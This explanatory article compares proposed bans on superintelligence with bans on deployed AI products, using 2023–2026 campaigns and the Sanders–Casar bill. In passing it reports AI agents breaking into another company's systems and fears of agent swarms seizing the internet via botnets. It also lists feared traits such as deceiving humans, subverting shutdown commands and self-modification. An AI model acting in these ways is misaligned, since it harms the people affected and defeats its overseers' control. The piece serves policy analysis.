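# Banning superintelligence and banning the AI systems already in use

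## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and what would a ban on a current system forbid?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built it. Since 2023 scientists, campaigners and some legislators have asked governments to forbid attempts to build it, while other people have wanted restrictions on AI products already on the market, such as chatbots and image generators. Both groups use the word "ban", which covers any legal rule against making, offering or using a system. The two bans would apply to different people and at different points in an AI model's life.

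### Superintelligence, general-purpose models and narrow tools

In the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people "in practically every field", from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. The definition requires both ability far above the best humans and breadth across fields. A chess program that beats every living player is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. A general-purpose model has the breadth, since the same system can draft a letter, translate it and write a computer program, but it need not do any of these better than a competent person.

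Many writers place artificial general intelligence, or AGI, between general-purpose models and superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use AGI for systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains, and they expect such systems to arrive before superintelligence. People disagree about whether AGI already exists. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A court applying a legal test of "human level" would find the question at least as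 hard.

People who want a ban also disagree about how broad a system's abilities must be for it to count as superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release that the institute later republished, defines the term as AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks". The statement's preamble, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, has "essentially all" in place of "most". A machine that beat every living person at law, medicine and programming but remained a poor teacher and negotiator might well be a superintelligence under the press release's definition,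 but not under the preamble's. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill that the two American legislators introduced in September 2026, sets a lower bar than either, since a system would only have to match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

A ban on superintelligence is not aimed at narrow tools. Hardin contrasts superintelligence with controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education, and several signatories ask for more of these tools.

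### GPT-4, Midjourney and what replaced them

GPT-4 is a general-purpose text model that OpenAI released in March 2023. A user types a question or an instruction, and the model writes an answer, an essay or a piece of code. Like similar models, it gets its abilities from training, an automated process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs fit the training data. The scale of training is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating point operations). *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a likely figure for GPT-4 of around 2×10^25 FLOP, a two followed by twenty-five zeros, which was a great deal in 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025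 a single data center could complete more than twenty training runs of that size a month.

These figures are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that papers often do not report compute in a straightforward way, so the group has to estimate it. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI inferred 1.6×10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores and marked the number as low-precision.

Midjourney is an image generator that a San Francisco company of the same name opened to the public in July 2022. The user describes a picture in words and receives four candidate images. Midjourney is much closer to a narrow tool than GPT-4 is.

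GPT-4 became one of the two usual examples because it was the most capable text model available to the public in the spring of 2023, and an open letter that March called for a pause in training more powerful systems. Midjourney became the other because its images had become realistic enough to deceive people. A generated image of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat spread widely in 2023, and three artists had already sued the company that January over the use of their work in training.

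Both examples are now out of date. According to 9to5Mac, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, as the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra followed a year later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates that release to 17 November and lists rivals from the same ten days, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Google's Gemini 4. Fable 5.2 then took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Midjourney has reached version 8.2.

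"Current system" here means an AI model or product that people can use at the time in question. A person who wanted to ban current AI in 2023 had GPT-4 in mind, while someone who wants the same in December 2026 means GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A statute has to fix which systems it covers, and the method it uses affects whether it covers later models. A 2023 law that banned GPT-4 by name would not apply to any model on TecAdmin's list. A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, covers more models each year. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch expects around thirty such models by the start of 2027 and over two hundred by the start of 2030.

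### The stages at which a law can act

The earliest stage is research, before any model exists. Scher and colleagues propose that governments prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence, as well as research that would undermine verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. They suggest drawing on experience with existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

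The same draft forbids any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 took about twenty times that much compute to train, so nobody could train it again under the draft. Anyone with access to it could keep using it, though, because the agreement leaves existing AI available.

A law can also forbid possessing a trained model or the equipment for making one. Sanders and Casar want a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, which implies that just keeping one would be illegal.

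A developer releases a model when it makes the model available to others. Companies already limit release voluntarily. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI supplies its security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and, with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its checks. A release rule could therefore let a developer offer a model to some buyers but not others.

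After a system is released, the law can restrict what people do with it or which text and pictures it produces. Midjourney's own moderation shows how a rule on output works. Until May 2023, the company blocked prompts that contained certain words, including Xi Jinping's name. Since then, it has used an AI system that interprets the whole prompt, so a user can generate a portrait of Xi but not a picture of him under arrest.

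A ban on superintelligence has to apply early in development if its supporters are right about the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that humanity could not recover from a failure to control such a system, in which case a rule that applied only from release would come too late. A current system has already been trained, so legislators can forbid repeating that training, but any other prohibition has to cover possession, release, use or output.

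### Five things a ban can name

Besides choosing a stage, the drafter must decide what the rule is about.

A ban can forbid AI that has a particular capability. In the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar wants to halt AI that can develop biochemical weapons. Such a rule targets the danger directly, but somebody has to test for the capability, and they can only do that once a model exists.

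A ban can instead prohibit a method of developing AI. The obvious candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Casar also mentions this, but words it as another capability to be halted. A ban on the method would apply to how a laboratory works, regardless of how capable the resulting model is.

Inputs are easier to inspect. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a type of specialised AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors can count chips, and they can in principle add up training compute, but an input is an imperfect stand-in for what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concerns a case in point: OpenAI's newer flagship needed a smaller final training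 run than the model before it. A regulator who went by that number alone would have taken the older model for the greater risk. (Counting the experiments that preceded the final run, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more.)

A product ban is the simplest to write. An order that Midjourney, Inc. stop offering version 8.2 would clearly cover one product, but it would effectively end once the company released version 9, unless the order also covered successors.

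Finally, a ban can cover a particular use of a system. A law against making sexual images of a real person without their consent would apply to the user of any generator, but would leave all the generators on sale.

Bans on superintelligence forbid a capability and aim to prevent it by restricting methods and inputs. A capability or resource that a law restricts because it could lead to superintelligence is called a precursor. Bans on current systems usually forbid a product or a use. The two kinds of ban can overlap, because a product can contain a precursor. OpenAI rates its models for several kinds of risk, and GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, as the Russian-language site InfoCity reported in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The rating is OpenAI's own, and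 it is much weaker than a finding that Astra can improve itself unaided. Still, a rule written to restrict precursors to superintelligence could also cover a service that ordinary subscribers pay for.

### Prohibition, pause and licensing

Bans also differ in how they end. A prohibition has no end date and lasts until stated conditions are met or the legislature changes the law. The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says this is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description fits the intention, but a developer who could not meet the conditions would still be legally prohibited from building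 superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues think the wait could last decades.

A pause, or moratorium, is designed to end on a set date or when rules are in place. According to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist.

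Licensing allows an activity only with official approval. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Official review alone is not licensing. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions an executive order of June 2026 under which American developers may voluntarily show their models to the government before release. Developers who decline can still release their models.

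### Users, copies and definitions

An official who wants to ban GPT-6.2 Astra knows its name, maker and price, but people are already using it. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* that hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, most of them for free, and many of them would lose a product they use if the leading ones were banned. Copies of a model can also make a ban hard to enforce. All the models on TecAdmin's November list have closed weights, which means they run on computers controlled by the developer or its partners, who can switch them off. Other developers publish their weights, as Baidu did with a model the same month. Anyone can then download and run such an open-weights model, and an order to the developer would not affect the copies already made.

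Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so it has no users who would lose a service and object, and no copies to track down. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed ban would still forgo beneficial capabilities and burden industry and financial markets. The difficulty is that legislators must define superintelligence before it exists. A model can't be tested before it is trained, so a law meant to prevent the training has to limit chips, compute or research topics, and legislators have to guess what those limits should be. Scher and colleagues set their threshold low because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. Two open-weights models from 2025 already exceed it, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24.

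## Who has called for a ban, and who is against it?

### A six-month pause and an indefinite halt

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which would have left GPT-4 itself on sale. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

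Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the letter because he thought its request was far too small. The signatories wanted time to write rules, but he thought nobody yet knew any that would work. A week later, he argued in TIME that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was the death of everyone on Earth. He thought the research needed to prevent this could take thirty years or more. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a ceiling on training compute that would fall as training methods improved. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

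No major developer paused. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Some AI ethics researchers complained that the letter distracted people from harm that was already happening. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it, which committed them to little, since it didn't ask for any particular law. The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute that year to test models and study their risks.

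In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their safety to doing human psychology with bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for experiments, but it has less force against a pause for writing rules, which is what the signatories wanted. The United States still had no federal law on frontier models when far more capable ones arrived.

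### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the institute's earlier demand, this one had no end date and did not use an existing model as a benchmark.

Hardin lists an unusual mix of signatories. They include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, along with five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatories. The company heads who had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction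 did not sign this one.

The signatories have different aims. Bengio told the institute that science must find out how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating it immoral and completely unnecessary. People who hope for superintelligence eventually and people who never want it can both sign a call for a prohibition that includes conditions for lifting it.

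The sentence leaves out most of what a legislator would need. It doesn't specify who would declare a consensus, how much public support would count as strong, or which country's public it means. It is also unclear whether "development" begins with research, with a training run or at some measured level of ability. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, objected that any workable version would be much less pleasant to sign, because stopping everybody everywhere would take a global organisation with enormous power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out the plans. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that reformers had demanded an end to child labour before anyone settled the definitions of "child" and "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement.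 Tegmark's example does justify making the demand early, but it is less useful for drafting the law, because nobody has seen a superintelligence, whereas factory inspectors already knew what a child looked like.

The first condition is plainly not met at present. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, that is, to ensure that its goals are the ones people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. It would become difficult to judge whether the condition was met once many researchers thought the problem was solved and others did not. Governments could convene a panel like the one for climate change, or survey a defined group of researchers and set the share who must agree. The result might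 then be determined by who was included, particularly whether company employees were, since they know the systems best and also profit from them.

Ball's main worry was the condition "not until it is safe", because he could not see how research would go on under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written "never". To agree that a superintelligence will be safe, scientists would probably want evidence from systems that come close to it, and a strict prohibition would stop anyone from building those. A looser prohibition would have to specify how close developers could get.

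Public buy-in is easier to measure, at least within one country. A legislature could hold a referendum, or commission the same poll every year and set a threshold in advance. But a superintelligence built in California would also affect people in Lagos, who would have no say in either. A legislature could make both conditions testable, but only by adding choices that the 50,000 signatories never saw.

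### Prohibition or "pacing"

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slowdown, after the companies had mostly resisted earlier calls for one. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and a researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Campaigners told the company heads that a slowdown was the wrong remedy.

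Amodei says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the summer's attack convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, equally badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposes to "pace" development, which he says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian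 ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti replied that slowing down on the way to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Miotti founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that has drafted bills for legislators in Britain and the United States. He wants each country to prohibit superintelligence at home and then join a coalition that stops everyone else from building it, using the West's hold over the chip supply. He would let other AI development continue because he considers it vital for defence, science and the economy.

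In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Much of this disagreement comes from how each man describes the technology. Miotti defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that can outcompete humanity and that no human can control. If it is uncontrollable by definition, delaying it by two years is no improvement. Amodei thinks developers can reduce the danger through their choices, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly lower the risk. He doesn't estimate by how much, and Hubinger's admission about his own company suggests that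 nobody could do so reliably. Miotti, in turn, assumes in his definition that control is impossible but does not show it.

Amodei's objection about China is strongest against a ban by one country alone. Miotti also rejects a unilateral ban and wants bilateral agreements backed by deterrence. Whether a coalition could prevent development elsewhere is a separate question.

The two men's proposals also have more in common than their language suggests. The second essay outlines legislation with five principles, one of which is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Anyone who thinks recursive self-improvement is the most likely route to superintelligence could see a strict limit of this kind as a partial ban on the method. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development in general, but Miotti does not ask for that either. Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome,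 since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. He has said openly that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, some current employees of AI companies endorsed it. One was Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Sanders argued against merely slowing development, saying that a driver heading for a cliff brakes and does not "just ease up on the gas pedal".

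The 2023 demand for a pause has also returned. In the first week of December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least a million dollars for a halt to all frontier AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, wants the pause to give Congress enough time to write good legislation. The signatories of the first letter wanted a six-month pause for a similar reason.

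### Governments that said no

President Trump rejects the slowdown as well as the ban. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted him as saying of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". But he was probably talking about AI in general, because in the same speech he announced that American government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" made it sound fake. He clearly refused to restrict the industry, but the speech is poor evidence that he has considered machines more capable than people and decided in their favour.

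His reasons are economic growth and competition with China. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, one of his executive orders rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Later that month he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest AI companies. His vice president, J.D. Vance, has taken a different tone, telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", according to Miotti.

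Chinese commentary was hostile to pacing for another reason. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, calling the idea an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The complaint has some basis in Amodei's text, since he wants safety cooperation with China while the United States keeps restricting China's chip supply.

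The British government's refusal was milder. On 11 September more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. They also asked him to pursue an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Fifteen former ministers signed, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. According to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a short digest of the Guardian's story, the government was exploring future interventions. A Cabinet Office spokesperson had given some idea of the reasoning two days before the letter, telling LBC that Britain would keep testing the most advanced models and base policy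 on the evidence, and that no country could deal with the risks alone.

By the end of November Burnham had moved closer to the parliamentarians. He told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he promised to use the G20 presidency for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with four guardrails: human oversight, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The guardrails do not include a ban, but the principle behind the compact is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and a law enforcing this literally would forbid everything that Miotti calls superintelligence.

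### What the polls measured

Tegmark has claimed that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The figure appears to come from a poll of about 2,000 American adults that his institute commissioned in early autumn 2025 and released with the Statement. Hardin reports that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, 73% supported robust regulation, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The 95% would therefore be everyone who did not choose the status quo, including people who want ordinary regulation and people with no opinion.

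Only the 64% figure concerns a ban, and that ban is conditional. Hardin's press release does not include the question's wording. This matters because the Center for AI Safety describes the same result as support for waiting until superintelligence is "proven safe and controllable", and proof is a much stricter condition than agreement among scientists. Under either wording, many respondents were leaving the judgement to experts, so the Statement's second condition may depend a good deal on its first.

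By coincidence, 64% is also the share of Americans who told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in September 2026 that AI was developing "too fast". The Associated Press report gives neither the sample size nor the full question. A person can hold that view and want nothing stricter than audits. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites 67% who say "too quickly" and 2% who say "too slowly". He also says that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. He does not name a pollster for either finding. The second is about regulation, so a respondent could agree without having heard of superintelligence.

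Some of the public's hostility to AI is about the environment rather than dangerous machines. The Los Angeles Times reported that in another survey, which AP and NORC ran with the University of Chicago's energy institute, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Together, these polls show wide support in both parties for regulating AI. The evidence of public support for a ban on superintelligence is a single American poll, paid for by an organisation that campaigns for such a ban.

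### After the midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't distinguish voters afraid of extinction from those angry about a data center next door.

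The result gives supporters of a ban an audience they did not have before. The bill from Sanders and Casar had been unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it. One sponsor, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, wants Democrats to put a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI at the top of their agenda "on day 1". Sanders said in the first week of December that AI development should count as a national emergency.

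They do not have the votes to pass it over the president's objection. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a bill by refusing to end debate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes, so Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be very hard at today's level of concern, unless the sponsors weaken the rules so much that they are not especially useful.

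The Democrats are not united behind a ban. According to the Associated Press, the leading proposals in December were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, and some lawmakers wanted companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. Members had not agreed on whether federal law should override state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which would leave the practice legal. Lau and colleagues point out that the states may act sooner, since the Democrats also gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments.

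Wiblin thinks Congress can do a good deal despite the veto, such as questioning company staff under oath or attaching AI provisions to the annual defence bill. He does not expect a supermajority for anything stronger until AI does something at least as shocking as the summer's attack. If that happens, he guesses that the better-informed groups will rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence", because it is simple and easy to explain. He wants people to draft the legislation now, while they have time to get it right.

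## What would the 2026 bills prohibit, and would they catch today's systems?

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 (S. 5493), and Casar introduced it in the House the next day (H.R. 10538). Neither has become law. According to The Standard, the Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

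The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It would also pause work on the largest models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. A model could fall under one of these provisions but not another, so people who disagree about whether the bill would outlaw today's AI may have different provisions in mind.

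### A definition that changed in three weeks

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, before they introduced it. In a summary published at the time, they defined artificial superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. In a 23 September announcement, which Orlando Advocate reprinted, the sponsors defined superintelligence more narrowly, as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

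Both changes narrow the ban. The new definition excludes systems that equal people without surpassing them, which the old one covered. "A broad range" could be thirty tasks out of many thousands, whereas "most domains" means more than half of all domains. The short announcement also omits the clause about easy modification, though the bill may still include it. That clause would matter for a model whose developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, since other people can sometimes undo such training cheaply.

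The sponsors may have been correcting a slip. The press release that accompanied the summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the targets as systems that "surpass human intelligence", so the two documents set different thresholds on the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that Thursday, too. OpenAI's president suggested that the model might qualify as AGI, which is roughly what the summary's "match or exceed" would have prohibited.

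The stricter definition still has gaps, because it compares a system with "human" performance without specifying which humans. An average adult cannot translate Finnish, prove a theorem or debug a database, while a leading chatbot can do a fair job of all three. Current models might already outperform the average adult in most domains, but they would do much worse against the best specialist in each field. The result also depends on how the domains are divided. Counting law, medicine and programming separately but everything involved in raising a child as one domain would favor the machine. An agency could settle these questions by regulation, but people would face prison under this definition, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to know what it forbids.

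A system can also meet the definition because of the danger it poses, however it compares with people. In the 3 September summary, this part covered AI able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The later announcement has only "overthrowing the federal government". Removing "undermining" narrows the ban considerably, because the word could have covered a system that was just very good at spreading political lies.

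### The six precursor characteristics

A ban on superintelligence alone would do nothing until a system came close to it, so the precursor rule is meant to apply earlier. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, describes the rule in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and it counts a company's use of the system on its own premises as deployment.

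The first characteristic on the list is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Schlangen reports that the list also includes circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Uplift means help that lets people do something they otherwise could not, or do it faster. The sixth may be the ability to subvert a shutdown command, because the 3 September press release includes it among the dangerous abilities the bill would ban.

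Evaluators already try to measure these characteristics, unlike "human cognitive performance", but most of them come in degrees. A good chemistry textbook gives a weapons designer some uplift, and any language model that can play poker or write a murder mystery has some capacity to deceive people. The word "greatly" in the first characteristic sets a kind of minimum, but only for acceleration. Unless the bill gives minimums for the others, a prosecutor and a developer could agree on everything a model had done and still disagree about whether the model was legal.

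The words "could lead to" might narrow the ban or widen it, depending on how a court reads the list of traits. If a trait must be on the list and also be able to lead to superintelligence, a court could dismiss trivial cases, such as the poker player. If the list only gives examples, the ban would cover any trait that could lead to superintelligence, which might well include a better memory or a more efficient way of learning. According to Schlangen, the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

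### The pause above 10^25 operations

The pause would apply to an "advanced AI system," which the House bill generally defines as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, The Standard reports. Counting integer operations would prevent developers from avoiding the rule by doing more of the arithmetic in whole numbers. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2×10^25 operations, twice the threshold, and Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models of that scale by June 2025. The new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. The European Union's AI Act also has a threshold of 10^25, but developers who cross it may continue training if they meet duties such as testing and incident reporting.

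During the American pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that its developer had not yet released. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model with a shorter round of training. Models already on the market could stay there. If the pause had begun on 1 December 2026, subscribers could have kept using GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, but OpenAI could not have released its successor, and a hospital could not have fine-tuned Astra on its own records.

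It is less clear what OpenAI could do about a fault. Suppose users found a prompt that made Astra explain how to culture a dangerous virus. The company would normally train the model to refuse, which is fine-tuning, or add a separate program to check its answers. Adding the program could count as modifying the system if "system" includes the software between the trained model and the user as well as the model itself. A strict reading would leave known weaknesses unfixed while people got better at exploiting them. Legislators could avoid this with an exception for safety repairs.

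The pause would not cover smaller models. The open-weights models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took roughly half the compute that would trigger it, so anyone could keep modifying them. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs he hoped for, according to Roll Call. His statement about the bill's scope is consistent with the threshold, because most AI products are well below it.

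The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Neither condition has a deadline. A new cabinet department needs a secretary whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, so the president or the Senate could prolong the pause by doing nothing. A president who disliked the pause would have reason to hire quickly, but senators who wanted to extend it would have reason to reject nominees. Once the pause ended, licensing would replace it. Developers would have to submit a plan before starting work on an advanced model and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public.

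### Prison, forfeiture and destruction

Sanders and Casar would punish individuals with up to twenty years in prison, which they compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the maximum would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside the companies, who recklessly violate the law. The Standard mentions a ten-year ban from the AI industry for others. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or revoking its right to operate. Under the bill, a company could lose its authorisation and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation.

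In American criminal law, a person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and disregard it. Schlangen objects that the penalties therefore apply to more than intentional violations. The objection is strongest for the precursor rule. An executive might sincerely believe that her company's model is nowhere near superintelligence but have read an outside report that it is speeding up AI research. If she kept the model running, she would be disregarding a known risk. The sponsors could reply that legislators often choose a recklessness standard for dangerous activities because requiring intent would excuse anyone who had avoided thinking about the danger.

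The penalties would also make possession risky for private individuals. A person who downloads an open-weights model to a home computer possesses it, and Tom's Guide's account suggests that people with no connection to an AI company could go to prison. To be punished, a hobbyist would have to know about a model's dangerous trait and ignore it, but developers often publish their evaluation results next to the download link.

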